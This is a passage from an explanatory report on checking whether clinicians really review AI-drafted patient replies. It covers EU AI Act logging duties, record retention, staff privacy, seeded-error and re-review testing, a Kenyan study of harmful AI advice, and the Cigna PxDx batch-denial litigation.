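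E6(R3) took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. In the United States, the FDA published it as guidance that September. Bieze (2025) notes in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* that this guidance is not legally binding.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than patient charts, and its logging and oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The table summarises four of the Act's articles from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the text after the July 2026 amendments.

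| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's maker | Build in automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system |
| 14 | The system's maker | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | The system's maker | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The hospital or other organisation using it | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

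For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 12 requires a record of who verified a result, and Article 14 requires two people to confirm it. Neither duty applies to other uses, so a hospital could keep every log that Article 12 requires for a clinical system and still not know which doctor approved an output. Article 26 also does not specify how many minutes of "support" a reviewer needs.

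These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The EU AI Act*, the compliance guide from June 2026, still gives the original date. Hospitals may need the extra time, because only 26% of hospital representatives in a European study cited in the guide felt ready for the new obligations.

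Many systems will remain outside the duties for longer. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could keep using an old scan-reading system indefinitely without the logs the Act requires, though medical device law would still apply. A tool that drafts replies may never count as high-risk, depending on what its maker intends it to do.

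The rules for medical devices may also change again. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a European Commission proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to AI medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) dates the proposal to December 2025 and predicts that the revision of device law will settle how that law fits with the Act.

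### How long to keep the trail

Six months of logs is too little to trace the effects of many clinical errors. The coding error in QRISK2, the English heart-risk calculator, lasted seven years. If the calculator's logs had covered only the last six months, nobody could have used them to identify most of the patients affected.

Part 11 has a better rule, which is to keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes. The example hospital in *The EU AI Act* keeps identifiable AI outputs for as long as the law requires it to keep the medical record. It then deletes those outputs but keeps performance logs in which codes replace patients' identities.

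The clinic group doesn't have to keep every record for the same length of time. The input, original draft, version, edits and signature are needed to explain the reply, so the group should keep them as long as it keeps the reply. Second-by-second records of what a reviewer opened are mostly useful in the first months, while people can still remember the case, and they reveal the most about staff. The group could delete them after a year unless an investigation is under way.

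### An open window is not proof of reading

Dr Patel's record shows that the draft was on her screen for 76 seconds before she signed. She may have spent that time reading it or answering a colleague's question, so the record could overstate how long she reviewed the draft. The emergency department study of ambient scribes could understate review time, because its measure of editing time could leave out close reading.

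Logged review times are better for ruling out a careful review than for confirming one. At 240 words a minute, the 103-word draft in the San Diego elbow case takes about 26 seconds to read, and a fast reader might need 13. A signature after two seconds is therefore strong evidence that the signer didn't read the whole draft, but a signer who took 40 seconds may have reviewed it well or may not have been paying attention.

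Some careful reviews also leave no trace in the log. A doctor who saw the patient that morning may already know that the patient stopped apixaban, and may not need to open the chart. A log with no chart access would make this doctor look careless. Investigators should therefore treat the log as a reason to ask the reviewer a question. A test with seeded errors is a better way to check whether reviewers catch mistakes.

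### Staff privacy and fear of punishment

Logging keystrokes, scrolling or eye movements would provide slightly better evidence that a clinician had read the material, but a clinician can look at a wrong dose without noticing it. This logging would also give the employer a detailed record of each clinician's pace, breaks and bad days.

Managers can also use such a record for purposes unrelated to safety. UnitedHealth's subsidiary allegedly disciplined staff who strayed too far from an algorithm's projections, and a manager with the clinic group's logs could rank reviewers by how often their rejections slow the queue. Reviewers who expect this will probably protect themselves in ways that make the review worse, even though the log shows more diligence. They may leave drafts open while they do something else, click on the chart without reading it, or choose "style" as the reason for a rejection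 to hide that they missed the same error the day before.

Article 26 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, gives staff some protection by requiring employers to inform workers and their representatives before making them subject to a high-risk system at work. This duty doesn't limit what employers may do with reviewers' logs, though European data protection law also covers information about staff. If a hospital used AI to rate reviewers from their logs, the rating system would probably be high-risk too, because the Act's list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

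Anonymous statistics won't solve the problem in a small team, because in a clinic with two reviewers, each can work out the other's figures from the average. The group also needs some individual figures to know whose drafts to sample. It could give those figures to a safety lead who has no say over pay or promotion, let reviewers see their own records, and log each time someone looks up a named reviewer. If a worrying pattern appeared, the group would first read a sample of drafts and ask about workload.

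The group can't promise that logs will never count against anyone. A court may order the group to hand them over, and a reviewer who deliberately signs as a colleague should face consequences. But the group can write down beforehand which acts lead to discipline, and keep missed errors off that list. The log can also help reviewers if a patient is harmed, for example by showing that Dr Patel had 90 drafts waiting and 24 seconds for each. Without it, she would have to prove this from memory.

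## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

To find out whether reviewers like Dr Patel catch errors, the clinic group has to know which drafts were wrong and what its reviewers did with them.

### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 drafts, 30 of which are wrong. One rejects 24 of the wrong drafts and nothing else, so her detection rate is 80% and her rejection rate is 2.4%. The other rejects 24 drafts at random. His rejection rate is also 2.4%, but on average he catches only 2.4% of the wrong drafts, or fewer than one of the 30.

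A change in the rejection rate is just as ambiguous. If the first reviewer's rate falls to 1.2%, the vendor may have halved the error rate, in which case she still catches 80% of errors and three wrong replies per 1,000 go out. But if the error rate hasn't changed, she now catches only 40%, and 18 per 1,000 go out.

Four methods can help the group tell these cases apart. From weakest to strongest, they are studying review times and edits, having someone re-read a random sample, having two people review the same drafts independently, and planting known errors.

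Review times and edits are easy to collect because the software already records them, but it isn't possible to identify which drafts were wrong from them alone. They are most useful for deciding where to apply a stronger method.

### Re-reading a random sample

In a blind re-review, a second clinician reads a random sample of the AI's original drafts without knowing what the first reviewer did with them. Comparing the two reviews shows whether the first reviewer corrected the errors the second clinician found. The sample has to include drafts the first reviewer rejected, because accepted drafts would contain the errors that reviewer missed but few of the ones they caught.

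Reading 400 drafts at a minute each would take the second clinician almost seven hours, and about 12 of the drafts should be wrong. Suppose the first reviewers corrected nine of the 12, or 75%. With so few errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. To collect 100 errors, the clinician would have to read more than 3,300 drafts, which would take about 56 hours.

The second clinician makes mistakes too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records and human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and people. A third person should therefore settle disagreements. In their trajectory audit, Chen and colleagues had three annotators score each decision in a sample, and senior physicians settled the largest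 disagreements. A re-review still misses the errors that everyone overlooked, and those it finds are probably the easier ones, so it tends to make the first reviewers look better than they are.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The trajectory audit also cites a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in patients' final records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026) found these by re-reading records from 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Between July and September 2024, clinicians there could write their notes, press a button for advice from an early version of AI Consult, and then change the notes or leave them alone.

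The researchers drew a random sample of 1,469 visits, balanced by patients' age. Thirty Kenyan physicians compared the original notes, the AI's advice and the final notes. A second physician repeated the assessment for a random tenth of the visits without seeing the first physician's scores.

The physicians judged that the AI had made a harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42. They kept it out of the record in the other 48, a detection rate of 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%).

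Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians followed 58% of the AI's harmful advice and 22% of its beneficial advice. They also found that clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits. A manager who saw only that last figure might wrongly conclude that the clinicians were sceptical of the AI and unlikely to follow bad advice.

One possible reason is that beneficial advice often required a clinician to change a plan, whereas some harmful advice matched what the clinician had already written. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. In those cases the AI failed as a safety check but may not have made the patient's care worse, so the figure of 67 could overstate how much harm the AI introduced.

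The figure of 115 is also uncertain because about nine tenths of the visits had only one rater, and one physician raised ten of the 37 major concerns. All 30 physicians had passed a test on sample records, but they could pass with up to half of their answers differing slightly from the agreed ones. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 visits and found no patients harmed by the advice.

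Later studies of AI Consult focused more on patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Penda and OpenAI, found no case in patient safety reports where the tool's advice had actively caused harm. This is reassuring about obvious, serious harm, but clinicians can't report errors they haven't noticed. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that the study's reductions in clinical errors may be inflated, because errors were unusually common to begin with and the researchers measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way.

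University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Such a trial is not sensitive enough to test whether reviewers catch errors. In the 2024 sample, harmful advice entered 4.6% of records. If one in 20 of those cases led to a treatment failure, the failure rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, too little for this trial to distinguish from chance.

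### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two independent reviews of the same drafts can give an estimate of the errors that nobody found. Suppose two reviewers in the clinic group each read the same 1,000 drafts. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then 18 must be 60% of the total, which makes the total 30:

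estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors in common = 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

If one reviewer finds 20 errors, a second finds 18, and 12 of these are the same, they have found 26 different errors between them (20 + 18 − 12). The estimated total is 30 (20 × 18 ÷ 12), so both reviewers have probably missed about four. On that estimate, the first reviewer detects 67% of errors and the second 60%.

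Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. With 10 errors in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 36, and the reviewers would have missed eight. With 14 in common, they would have missed about two. Someone also has to check that each listed error is real, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises push the estimate up.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the second reviewer to find. Reviewers who read the same AI draft are unlikely to be independent, even if they never speak to each other. If the draft reads smoothly but leaves out a patient's second question, both may forget that she asked it. Suppose the 1,000 drafts contain ten more errors that neither reviewer would ever notice. Their lists would not change, so the formula's estimate would still be 30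 errors, but the true total would be 40 and they would have missed 14 instead of four.

A mammography experiment suggests how far off the estimate can be. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) let second readers see the marks a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, had made on the images. The table covers the 368 double readings of a breast with cancer.

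| Who found the cancer | Readings |
|---|---|
| Both readers | 303 |
| First reader only | 13 |
| Second reader only | 20 |
| Neither | 32 |

The formula would estimate from the first three rows that both readers missed the cancer about once, but they both missed it 32 times. The shared marks may explain only part of the gap, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see and the same cancers are counted several times. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a radiologist, so they were not simply deferring to the AI.

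The clinic group could make its two reviews more independent by hiding the draft from one reviewer, who would read only the message and chart and list what a safe reply must contain. Someone would then compare the draft with the list. This takes longer, but it prevents a smoothly written draft from making an omission look natural to that reviewer. Both reviewers could still miss the same point if it was hard to find in the chart, so the group should treat the estimated number of missed errors as a minimum.

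### Planting known errors

Seeded errors largely avoid this problem because the group knows how many it planted and where. Other professions have used them for years.

Airports routinely use software to add stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags. The security officers who screen the bags then learn whether they spotted them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to recognise the flaws, a high score may be weak evidence that they can spot real threats.

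In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers and called 20% of the 50 planted normal mammograms abnormal. A test of AI review also needs drafts without errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Evans and colleagues suggest that planting cases could become part of routine quality audits.

Dutch hospital pharmacies have used invented patients to test how well they check prescriptions. Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013), in *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, gave 57 pharmacies medication records containing deliberate mistakes and concluded that the checks could be better. Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel (2024) describe a permanent version of the test that emails two invented patients to each participating pharmacy every three months. A working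 group decides in advance how the pharmacy should handle each mistake, which prevents arguments about the score. But a pharmacist who gets a test patient by email knows it is a test, and may check more carefully than usual.

A single average can also hide dangerous gaps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving patients opioids, health care staff caught or avoided a median of six out of eight planted errors and hazards. Of these staff, 95% drew up the correct volume, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

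### Keeping the test safe and realistic

Planted errors must not reach patients. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names, birth dates and identity numbers, and blocked them from the official reports. The clinic group could use invented patients whose messages cannot reach a real inbox. If it planted errors in drafts for real patients instead, those patients' safety would depend entirely on the software that intercepts the reply, and they would wait longer for an answer.

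The software should reveal a planted draft as soon as a reviewer decides on it, before anyone tries to telephone an invented patient. Until then, reviewers still have to treat every alarming draft as real. The audit trail should label planted drafts as tests, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake them for real advice, and the group has to leave them out of its ordinary statistics. Someone should confirm each evening that every planted draft is accounted for.

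Staff must know that some drafts are planted, but not which ones. All 14 radiologists in the mammography study had consented in writing, and none reported recognising a planted case during normal work, so telling staff need not spoil the test. Secret tests would probably do more damage, because reviewers who discovered one might suspect that every odd draft was a trap set by management.

The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. Wrong doses are easy to invent, but in the Kenyan sample only six of the 115 harmful recommendations involved dosing. Fifty-four involved an inappropriate medicine and 37 involved a critical diagnosis that the AI had left out. Real errors can be ones that a test designer would not think of. For example, the Kenyan tool once misread "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

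The clinic group can take realistic errors from its rejection records, but these contain only the errors that reviewers caught. A test built entirely from them would be too easy, so the group should add errors found in blind re-reviews. It can also give the drafting tool an outdated medication list and let it write the faulty draft itself. This avoids errors that stand out because they are written in a different style.

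### How much 100 planted errors can prove

Suppose the clinic group plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 70. The observed detection rate is 70%, but another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different number. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

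Here p is the observed rate (0.70), n is the number of planted errors (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 60% to 78%, well below the 90% that the committee requires before each increase in volume, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance.

With 100 planted errors, the whole range of plausible catch rates lies above 90% only if reviewers catch at least 96, and below 90% only if they catch 84 or fewer. A score of 85 to 95 doesn't settle whether the true rate is above or below 90%. In that case, it is more sensible to hold the volume steady and plant more errors than to count 91 as a pass and 89 as a failure.

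Scores for individual reviewers are much weaker evidence. If each of the ten reviewers gets ten planted errors, the true catch rate of one who catches seven could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, and that of one who catches all ten could be anywhere from 72% to 100%, so the two could be equally good. Differences in a ranking of reviewers would therefore be mostly due to chance for many months.

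Planting errors faster finishes the test sooner but can distort the result, because people find errors more easily when errors are more common. At the starting volume of 100 drafts a day, planting five errors a day would complete the test in 20 working days but raise the share of wrong drafts from 3% to nearly 8%. Planting one a day would raise the share only to 4%, but the test would take about five months. At 1,000 drafts a day, the group could plant ten a day for the same 4% and finish in two weeks.

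The mix of errors matters as well. Suppose 50 of the 100 planted errors were wrong facts, of which reviewers caught 45, and 50 were omissions, of which they caught 25. If 80% of the AI's real errors are omissions, the detection rate in daily work is closer to 58% than 70%:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

### When to add time, change the screen or withdraw the tool

Under European rules, many airports take screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate off the job until they have retrained and passed a test. The rule is useful because it fixes the consequence in advance, but it assumes the screener is at fault. In the clinic group, the schedule, the screen or the AI could just as well be at fault. Poursoltan and colleagues list possible responses to AI review data, ranging from a better prompt or interface to restrictions on use in riskier situations and, for automated systems, suspension and decommissioning.

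The group can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. It could plant another 100 omissions and give reviewers twice as long for half of them. If reviewers caught 25 of 50 in the normal time and 38 of 50 in double the time, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the group should add paid time or produce fewer drafts. If extra time made no difference, it should change the screen, perhaps by listing the patient's questions beside the draft, and test again.

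| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch clearly more when they have longer | More paid time or fewer drafts |
| Misses cluster in one kind of error, even with enough time | Change the screen for that kind of error, then repeat the test |
| One reviewer does clearly worse over many planted errors | Check the reviewer's workload first, then retrain and retest |
| Result is unclear, and a miss could cause severe harm | Stop drafting replies on that subject while testing continues |
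| Detection stays too low after changes to time and screen | Withdraw the tool from that use |

The fourth row has a different rule for uncertain results when a mistake could be severe. If reviewers catch seven of ten planted errors about blood thinners, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, which is too wide a range to judge them by. Until the group knows more about how well reviewers catch these errors, staff can write the replies about blood thinners themselves, which adds little work because there are few of them.

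For the last row, the group needs to decide what counts as "too low". One answer is the point at which reviewed drafts become worse than replies that staff write without AI. The group can estimate the staff's own error rate by re-reviewing a sample of replies that they wrote from scratch. The break-even point is then:

break-even detection rate = 1 − (error rate of staff replies ÷ error rate of AI drafts)

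If staff make a serious error in 1% of their own replies and the AI makes one in 3% of its drafts, reviewers have to catch at least 67% of the AI's errors for the tool to be as safe as working without it. If they caught only 58%, the group would send more replies with serious errors than it did before it bought the tool. With the vendor's new model, at an error rate of 1.5%, reviewers would need to catch at least 33%. The committee can reasonably require more than this minimum, as it did when it set its 90% requirement, but a tool that stays below the minimum has no safety case.

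The same comparison can count against withdrawing the tool. In the Kenyan study, the physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the notes clinicians wrote before the AI gave any advice. The advice then helped clinicians at least partly reduce a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice entered the record in 67. Switching the tool off would have prevented both the reductions in risk and the harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues instead call for a tool that is easier to use and has local guardrails. Inappropriate medicines would be a natural place to start, since they made up almost half of the harmful recommendations.

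## How regulators, courts and boards use the records

If a regulator asks the clinic group to prove that its doctors really review the AI's drafts, the group can hand over signatures, review times, rejection reasons and the results of its seeded-error tests. The regulator could learn a lot from these records, but they might not change its decisions. Individual cases give some idea of whether they would, and one of the best documented concerns the American health insurer Cigna.

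### Cigna and the PxDx list

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna refuses certain claims. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. When a doctor bills for one of them, a software system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

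According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors seem to account for most of these denials. One denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

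The PxDx system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse cheaper claims. An ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the system's list. In a presentation, Cigna estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. It also predicted "a negative customer experience", but it added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

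Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did appeal. The doctor with the 121,000 denials had signed Cigna's letter refusing to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor had considered the records and still reached the wrong answer, so a slower review might not have helped.

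### What Cigna disputes

Cigna (2023) said in a July statement that PxDx is software that matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence or algorithm. The company said PxDx is used on claims for about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after patients have received them, so it doesn't deny anyone care. It also said most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim. In a longer explanation, Cigna added that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims.

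Most of this is consistent with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the system would have checked five million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them. A high approval rate doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the denials.

Cigna and the patients suing it mainly disagree about how its medical directors reviewed claims before denying them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. The patients called this superficial rubber-stamping.

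In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Whether the software counts as AI may therefore matter less than whether the doctor or the software made the decision.

### What counts, times and signatures can prove

The number of denials limits the average time a doctor could have spent on each one, so the dispute over the 1.2-second figure matters less than it seems. A doctor who worked on nothing but PxDx for eight hours a day over 40 working days would have about 1.15 million seconds, or 9.5 seconds for each of the 121,000 denials. Nobody can study a patient's file in that time. The calculation assumes that the scorecard counted denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

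A doctor might still be able to confirm in nine seconds that a claim for a vitamin D test includes none of the listed diagnoses. Whether that counts as a proper review depends on what the doctor was supposed to check.

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a denial letter | Which doctor took responsibility | That the doctor read anything |
| Denials per doctor per month | The longest average review that was possible | How the doctor divided the time among claims |
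| Time taken to sign a batch | That the doctor did not study each file while signing | That the denials were wrong |
| Procedure and diagnosis codes | Whether the claim met Cigna's list | Whether this patient needed the test |
| Successful appeal | That a later reviewer disagreed with one denial | How many other denials were wrong |

As in the UnitedHealth case, appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate in the Cigna case. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports that Cigna customers won about 80% of their appeals, but gives no source for the figure. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

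### The ruling in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued by Judge Dale Drozd in March 2025, decided which claims could proceed. The case had six plaintiffs by then.

The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Drozd found that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button". He therefore let three of the patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

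The judge also let two patients pursue a claim under a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) makes the same point about the whole ruling.

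Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves, because none of them had identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Together, these decisions mean patients may be able to challenge how an insurer made its decision without first proving that it owed them money. An organisation that promises a doctor's review could therefore face a legal challenge for failing to provide one, even if its decision was correct.

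Cigna's records helped it against three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. One of Cigna's medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use.

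A letter also mattered to a fourth patient, Randall Rentsch. The patients' complaint said he had received a letter in 2016 showing that Cigna had used PxDx. Partly for this reason, the judge ruled that Rentsch had brought two of his three claims too late. About a month later, Cigna denied having sent him that letter. An audit trail recording which process had handled each insurance claim could have settled the question for all four patients. Without one, how much a missing letter shows depends on how reliably the system sends letters.

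### The case in late 2026

The patients decided not to revise their complaint. By August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut.

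On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They argued that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Cigna had objected in 2025 that the reasons for denial differ between services and even between claims. Under the schedule both sides proposed, written arguments about the class would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, so a court may not decide before then whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims.

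The records also led to inquiries after outsiders saw them. Following ProPublica's report, the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna, and California's insurance department began coordinating with other states to investigate, Axios reports. Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade earlier, and the scorecards went out monthly to the doctors whose speed they measured.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

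The California law in the Cigna case predates the current generation of AI. The state added to it with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. Under the bill, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent, licensed professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, and must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers must let state regulators inspect the software and must periodically review its performance.

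SB 1120 lists what a doctor must consider in a review but doesn't say how long the review should take. An inspector can check the audit trail against that list. If the trail shows that a doctor signed a denial without opening the patient's history, the insurer has to explain how the doctor considered that history, for example by reading a summary on the same screen.

Arizona has addressed batch sign-off more directly. Since July 2026, it has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Fifty denials with the same signature time would be hard to reconcile with that rule unless the records showed that the doctor had reviewed them one by one beforehand.

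These state insurance laws generally cannot regulate employers that pay their workers' medical claims out of their own funds, even if an insurer handles the paperwork. They also cover only refusals of care, so they don't apply to the clinic group's draft replies, although a wrong reply can harm a patient just as much as a wrong denial.

### How regulators inspect the records

A regulator can sometimes act on a bad record without proving that anyone was harmed. FDA inspectors visiting a drug manufacturer can compare its reported test results with the audit trail from the laboratory's computers. They have repeatedly cited companies whose staff shared a login, switched off the audit trail or deleted unwanted results. They don't need to show that the medicine was defective, because the company has a legal duty to keep reliable records. Patients who sue, however, usually have to show how the failure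 affected them, as three of the Cigna plaintiffs found.

These inspections cover drug production, and the FDA also checks records in clinical trials, but it doesn't routinely visit clinics to see how doctors sign off AI drafts. The clinic group can still use the same method by tracing a few sent replies back to the original draft, the reviewer and the reason for any change. If nobody at the group can do this for a reply from last month, an outside inspector won't be able to either.

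Medicare's auditors have also checked whether the decisions themselves were right. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had physicians and coverage experts review the case files for 250 treatment requests that 15 large private Medicare insurers had refused during one week in June 2019. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

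The auditors also found that this had happened because some insurers had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, and some had asked for documents they didn't need. Medicare cited the inspector general's findings when it later restricted insurers' use of their own criteria, from 2024. This is a fairly clear example of case records contributing to a change in regulation, although patients, doctors and politicians were also complaining about refusals at the time. The content of the files and the grounds for refusal showed which rule needed changing, which a list of signatures and times could not have done.

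European and British regulators depend more on what medical device manufacturers tell them. Manufacturers must report serious incidents and investigate their causes. EU law also requires them to report a significant rise in less serious problems. In June 2025, Britain strengthened its rules on monitoring devices after sale.

A hospital's rejection records could reveal such a rise early, but only if somebody sends them to the manufacturer or the regulator. When the clinic group's reviewers caught 32 drafts that named a discontinued medicine, they prevented harm to those patients. If the group doesn't report the fault, other clinics with the same update will have to find it themselves. The drafting tool may not legally be a medical device, so the vendor might have no duty to warn them either. The group can partly address this by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to notify all its customers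 of serious faults.

### When detailed records help and when they expose

An organisation with good records can defend a careful decision. If a patient of the clinic group has a stroke and her family blames a reply about blood thinners, the audit trail can show that Dr Patel corrected the draft before it went out.

The records can also show that an organisation knew about a danger. Cigna's presentation about the nerve test is awkward for the company because it showed the expected savings next to the expected effect on patients. In the UnitedHealth case, the court has ordered the company to hand over staff evaluations and pay records that were probably not written for a court to read.

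This could make people less frank. A reviewer might write "other" instead of "tool still recommends discontinued drugs" if she thinks a lawyer could read the second phrase aloud. A manager might phone instead of emailing. The group would then lose the information it needs to fix the fault, and a rule meant to protect patients would leave them worse off.

Under a 2005 US federal law, courts generally cannot order the release of safety analyses that hospitals and clinics send to a registered patient safety organisation. The law doesn't protect original records such as the patient's chart. The clinic group could therefore probably protect a discussion of why its reviewers miss omissions, but not the draft, the reply or the chart entries.

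Keeping records secret also has drawbacks. If Cigna's scorecards had stayed inside the company, patients and state regulators would have had little reason to question the process. An organisation that could hide every record of a fault would also feel less pressure to correct it. A sensible compromise is to keep the facts of each case available to courts and regulators while protecting staff discussions about what went wrong.

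Careful wording can reduce the legal risk of a recorded reason without making the reason less useful. "Draft says to take apixaban; chart shows it stopped on 3 March" is more useful to an engineer than "this tool is going to kill someone", and is harder to quote out of context. But the group should never tell staff to leave out a danger. Leaving the field blank offers little protection if the drafts show the same error 32 times. The greatest legal exposure probably comes from managers ignoring a warning they received, and they can avoid it by acting on the warning.

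The fear may also be stronger in theory than in practice. The Boston clinicians who typed angry comments about faulty alerts did so in a hospital system, under their own accounts. Perhaps they thought nobody would read the comments. The clinic group's weekly check of "style" rejections should show whether its own staff are holding back.

### What directors have to watch

A board of directors decides how much money and attention the organisation gives to the people who review drafts. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and they must respond to its warnings. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company.

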